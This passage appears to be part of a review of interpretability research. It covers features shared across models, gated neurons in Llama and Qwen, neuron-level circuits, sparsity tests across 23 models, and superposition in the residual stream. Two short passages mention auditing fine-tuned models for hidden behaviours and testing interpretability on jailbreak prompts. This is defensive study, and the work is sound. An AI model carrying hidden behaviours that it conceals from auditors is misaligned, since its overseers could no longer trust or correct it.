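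The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to both text and pictures, but it has a similar limitation because it belongs to a single model that processes both. In October 2025, Anthropic reported preliminary results on Claude models that received drawings as text. A feature that responds to descriptions of eyes in several languages also fired on the eyes of faces made of keyboard characters, and on code that draws eyes as circles. An "@" activated it only after enough of a head had appeared. Suppressing a "smile" feature made the model draw a frown. The eye feature therefore connects different kinds of text, but the work involved no vision network.

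A shared feature is also hard to define when one model takes images and the other takes text. Olah and colleagues defined a feature as a function of the input, and InceptionV1 and a text-only model have no inputs in common. They could share a dog feature only in the looser sense that both respond to evidence of dogs, InceptionV1 to snouts and fur and the text model to words. A shared circuit is even harder to define, because the earlier features that feed into the two dog features would have nothing obvious in common.

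A way of arranging features does seem to recur across models. The character-counting features in Claude 3.5 Haiku resemble InceptionV1's curve detectors in their arrangement. The models share this motif rather than the features themselves, and the comparison is so far based on a few families of features.

Researchers could test for shared features more directly by giving photographs to a network that has never seen text, and captions of the same photographs to a model that has never seen images. They would still face the problem Olah and colleagues raised about fur and dogs. A neuron for fur in the first network could correlate well with a feature for the word "dog" in the second, and researchers would need photographs and captions of other furry animals, such as bears, to tell the two apart.

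## The return to single neurons in language models in 2026

The circuits group explained InceptionV1 mostly in terms of single neurons, but two studies in 2023 suggested that this approach would not work for language models. Bricken and colleagues had neurons rated for interpretability from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0. At OpenAI, the automated project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders and transcoders. In 2026, several groups went back to studying neurons, this time in newer models, and got very different results.

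### Gated neurons

The neurons themselves had changed by then. A neuron in InceptionV1 takes one weighted sum of its inputs and cuts it off at zero. A neuron in Llama or Qwen, two families of open language models, takes two weighted sums of the residual stream, called the gate and the up value, and combines them:

activation = SiLU(gate) × up, where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + exp(−z))

SiLU hardly changes large positive numbers and turns large negative ones into almost nothing. The gate therefore mostly controls whether the neuron is active, while the up value can make the activation positive or negative. With invented inputs of 3 and 2, the four combinations of signs give:

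| Gate | Up | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.72 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 |

A neuron adds its activation times a fixed output vector, w, to the residual stream, so positive and negative activations have opposite effects on the rest of the model. If w makes "hot" more likely and "cold" less likely, a strong negative activation favours "cold". A neuron with two clear, opposite roles may look polysemantic to someone who pools the text that produces positive activations with the text that produces negative ones. Cammarata calls the two signs poles and judges each separately.

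Even the sign of the activation doesn't show the signs of the inputs, since a positive activation can come from two positive inputs or two negative ones. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool that shows examples for all four sign combinations, because in some neurons these have quite different functions.

### Circuits made of neurons

By 2026, most researchers who traced detailed circuits used learned features as the nodes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether neurons would work as well. They used Llama 3.1 8B, which has 458,752 MLP neurons, and a standard set of sentences in which the verb must agree with the subject. For example, after "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has".

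They ranked the neurons by their estimated influence on this preference, kept the top ones, and fixed all the others at their average activations. If the preference is the logit of the right verb minus that of the wrong one, then

faithfulness = (preference with the circuit − baseline) / (preference in the full model − baseline)

where the baseline is the preference when every neuron is fixed at its average. Suppose the full model's preference is 4, the baseline is 0 and the circuit gives 3.8. The faithfulness is then 0.95. They also ran the reverse test, fixing only the circuit's neurons, which should bring the preference down to the baseline if the circuit is complete.

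About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, which made neurons about as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, which belong to the residual stream and have no privileged basis. Using the hidden neurons instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap by switching to RelP, an attribution method that replaces each nonlinear operation with a linear approximation for the given input. Like the attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, RelP holds attention patterns fixed and does not explain them.

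The first change also matters for the history, because part of the evidence against neurons came from a baseline that did not consist of neurons in the relevant sense, much like the 768 output coordinates that Bolukbasi and colleagues had studied in BERT. Subject-verb agreement is a simple task, but Arora and colleagues report that further results from two Gemma 2 models, with a different family of autoencoders, support the same conclusion. The connections were far less compact than the neurons, and when Arora and colleagues removed connections too, they had to keep around 100,000 to hold faithfulness above 80%.

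They then repeated the Dallas experiment on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. Automatic tracing found 257 influential neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that match the ones in Haiku, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing a group's activations changed the model's answer in every case except "state". When they suppressed the Texas neurons, for instance, the model named the capitals of other states.

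The match looks neater than it was because the researchers picked 23 of the 257 neurons already knowing which groups to expect. The automatic labels were also rough. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and one "Austin" neuron has the description "words ending in 'un'". The best evidence is a test of a single neuron in layer 23 on all 50 questions in the researchers' dataset. Lowering its negative activation changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. Huang and colleagues had found almost no effect of this kind when they changed single neurons in GPT-2.

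### One main job for most poles

Arora and colleagues' result doesn't show that neurons usually have one meaning, because a circuit can be small even if its neurons have other jobs elsewhere. Cammarata makes that stronger claim. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

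These percentages are for individual poles. If a neuron's two poles were independent, about 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) would have one main job at each pole, and many of those would still have two different jobs overall.

The estimate also depends on how weak an activation one counts. Cammarata describes a neuron for Donald Trump whose weaker activations include MAGA hats and people connected with him, and a neuron for the Titanic whose weaker activations include other voyages and steam engines. He prefers to give more weight to strong activations. On that basis, he estimates from small samples he examined more closely that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. This standard is looser than requiring a single function, since a neuron that responds to a mixture of related things also meets it.

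Raters must also judge what counts as one thing. During training, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata regards this as a single job that grew by recursive generalization, the process he also proposes for InceptionV1. A rater who saw only the finished neuron might reasonably count two jobs. Cammarata warns against treating any single score as precise and says he included the numbers because early readers felt lost without them.

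Some apparent second functions were errors in the audit. The tool used only the text before each activation, so it missed that the Titanic neuron often fires just before "boat". This favours Cammarata's view, although a closer look could also find second functions that a quick audit missed.

### Removing the weak activations

Cammarata and four others at Goodfire tested neurons more systematically in a companion paper. Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. At each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

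Few neurons therefore matter much at any one token. To find out what those neurons mean, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier components drove each neuron and which later ones used its output. They then grouped these small circuits into modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, and the rest had a few. A neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare "Tornado" mode. The researchers grouped activations by how the model uses them, so they didn't have to judge whether two passages look alike, but they still had to choose how finely to group the circuits.

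AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote a description of each. Tigges and colleagues tested these descriptions in several ways:

- A judge model used them to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- When the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted activations simulated from its description, they recovered 73% of the damage that the test allowed them to repair. This applied to strong activations.
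- The agents used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The comparison with random text is the easiest of these tests. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right about 95% of the passages of each kind. In a million passages, the judge finds 950 of the 1,000 real cases but also picks 49,950 wrong ones, so fewer than 2% of its picks are correct. Random text also contains few near misses. This weakness also inflated the scores of GPT-4's descriptions in 2023. The simulation test is harder because the substituted activations have to work inside the model.

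Tigges and colleagues found some genuinely polysemantic neurons. Their descriptions of neurons work best on strong activations, above a neuron's 97th percentile or below its 3rd. They argue that these activations also have most of the influence on the model.

### The same test on 23 models

The 92.2% figure comes from one model, so inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning every token uses the whole MLP layer. The study allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model needed per token.

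Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed about twenty times as many per token. The number needed per token also rose with model size in the other dense families.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
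|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These numbers are compatible with the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found, because the two tests have different requirements. A circuit for subject-verb agreement has to preserve one choice between two verbs in simple sentences, with the other neurons fixed at their averages. The test on 23 models sets the other neurons to zero, and the neurons that are kept have to preserve the model's predictions over its whole vocabulary on ordinary text.

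The result is compatible with the claim that neurons have one main job, since 286,000 neurons could each have a clear meaning, but it makes the claim less useful for explaining everything a model does at one token. It also casts doubt on descriptions that cover only the strongest activations. In the largest Gemma model, the average neuron is needed on 21.5% of tokens, but activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd make up only 6%. Descriptions using the same cut-off there would miss most of the tokens on which the neuron is needed. The mismatch is much smaller in the experts that Goodfire tested, where 7.8% of activations were enough.

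inneratom-ai also points out that Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched. This is an extra MLP that processes every token. Counting its neurons raises the share that the model keeps from about 8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together brings the share needed down to 12%, which is still sparser than any figure for the Gemma family.

The router could make an expert's neurons look more selective than they are, because they receive only the tokens that the router sends to that expert. If one expert receives mostly numbers, its neurons can hardly respond to anything else. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. That check has not yet covered Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

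### The choice of text

All these measurements are averages over some collection of text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) objected that interpretability is most needed when a model does something unexpected, and asked which documents Goodfire had used. They suggested testing on invented patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, system prompts, jailbreaks and tokens known to make models behave strangely. They also proposed that an explanation should predict behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

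The post reports no experiments, but the concern is reasonable. If a model's loss is 2, a rise of 2.9% is 0.058. The loss could rise by that much at every token, or by 5.8 at one token in a hundred and not at all elsewhere. A rise of 5.8 makes the correct token about 330 times less likely. The average is the same in both cases, and jailbreaks would be a small part of any ordinary corpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already found that a unit's apparent meaning could change from one collection of text to another.

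### What a neuron fires on and what it adds

Most of the methods so far start with the text that activates a neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked mainly at what the neuron adds to the residual stream. Their work came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme.

The paper's opening example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It fires on a question about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The answers are "John the Ripper" and "John", and the neuron makes "John" more likely in both cases. An automatically generated description of the text that activates the neuron does not mention John. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds a positive multiple of −w to the residual stream, where w is its output weight vector.

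Shone and Dunlap read such vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues had introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of how much a small change in each number at one layer would change each number later in the model. The lens averages these tables over many token positions and uses the result to translate a vector into concepts that the model is ready to put into words.

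By this method, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This is a different claim from Cammarata's, since the John neuron passes this test even if password crackers and Gospels count as two separate jobs. The lens may also miss some contributions, because it picks out concepts that the model could verbalise. A neuron that helped to count characters in a line might add something that no obvious word describes. Anthropic has also reported that some token positions contribute very noisy tables, which corrupt the average.

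The distinction between when a neuron fires and what it adds partly answers Olah and colleagues' objection that a weight between two polysemantic neurons has too many possible meanings. A later neuron receives only the John neuron's output, which differs between the two contexts only in size. The John neuron's outgoing weights can therefore have one meaning, even though its incoming weights have to account for two kinds of text.

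Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. This supports redundancy as an explanation for Huang and colleagues' negative result with single neurons.

In the companion piece, Shone and Dunlap tested practical uses for neurons chosen, without further training, by what they fire on and what they add. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

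However, a good steering vector is not necessarily a good explanation. The *Neuron Persona Library*, an online collection, shows how Qwen3-8B answers "Who are you?" when one neuron's output vector is added to or subtracted from the residual stream. In 34,220 of 884,736 cases, or about 4%, the model gave an identity other than an AI, such as "a smallpox virus". The added vector could be 1.25 times as long as the stream's typical vector, far more than one neuron would normally contribute. The collection therefore records what these directions can do at extreme strengths, and the neurons may have quite different roles in ordinary use.

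Some researchers still think a neuron's weights need to be taken apart. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) compare a neuron's weights with every token in the vocabulary. When a neuron has one coherent meaning, a few tokens tend to match its weights much more strongly than the rest. Their method splits the neuron into readable parts by searching for rotations that show this pattern, without running the model on any text.

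### Why the 2023 figures were so much lower

The 1.7% and 90% figures measure different things, so the change does not mean that neurons became 50 times easier to interpret. OpenAI's figure depended on how well GPT-4 could predict activations from a description it had written. Cammarata's depends on whether a pole seems to have one main job, allowing for related offshoots.

Better tools explain some of the difference. OpenAI reported in 2023 that scores rose when more capable models wrote the descriptions, though GPT-4 still did worse than people. Scores also rose when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its descriptions, as the agents of 2026 routinely do. The models being studied also matter. OpenAI got better scores from models trained with other activation functions, and neither GPT-2 nor the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied has gated neurons.

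Thresholds and definitions can't account for everything. Bricken and colleagues' rater gave a score of 0 when he could form no hypothesis, so a looser definition of "one thing" would not have made the neuron interpretable. He gave learned features a median score of 12, so he could recognise a meaning when there was one. His examples came from the whole range of activations, whereas Cammarata relies more on strong ones, but the size of the gap suggests that the model itself was harder to read.

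That model had only 512 neurons for all of its training text. One of them was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean. Cammarata argues that a small network merely has coarser categories, but it is hard to see what category those four share. As Bricken and colleagues had argued, a language model with so few neurons can lower its loss by giving one neuron several unrelated meanings. Each finding could therefore be right about its own model. Researchers could separate the causes of the difference by applying the 2023 rating procedure to Qwen3-32B and the 2026 audit to the one-layer model.

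### Superposition in the residual stream

Linsefors proposes that large language models do use superposition, but in the residual stream and not among the MLP neurons. This applies to models that are well trained and near their full capacity, since a model with room to spare has no need to compress anything. Linsefors gives four reasons:

- Superposition everywhere would create too much interference.
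- The stream needs compression more than the MLP layers do.
- Extra machinery to correct the errors would probably cost more than it saved.
- Parameter decomposition found fewer active pieces in a model's MLP layers than there are neurons.

The second reason is the strongest, because every layer has to share the same narrow stream. The count of pieces is weaker evidence because it comes from a small model and depends on a decomposition method that may have missed some pieces or merged others.

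This view would explain how neurons can be fairly clean while the connections between them remain hard to read. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* still describes neurons as polysemantic and uses transcoder features instead, but the interference it studies comes from the narrow stream, which would affect neurons in the same way. One feature responds mainly to the ends of words in French and other European languages, yet its largest weights point to tokens in Arabic script. Those weights have little effect on the model's predictions, and any effect they do have is harmful. Similar weights would remain between neurons even if we knew exactly what every neuron responds to.
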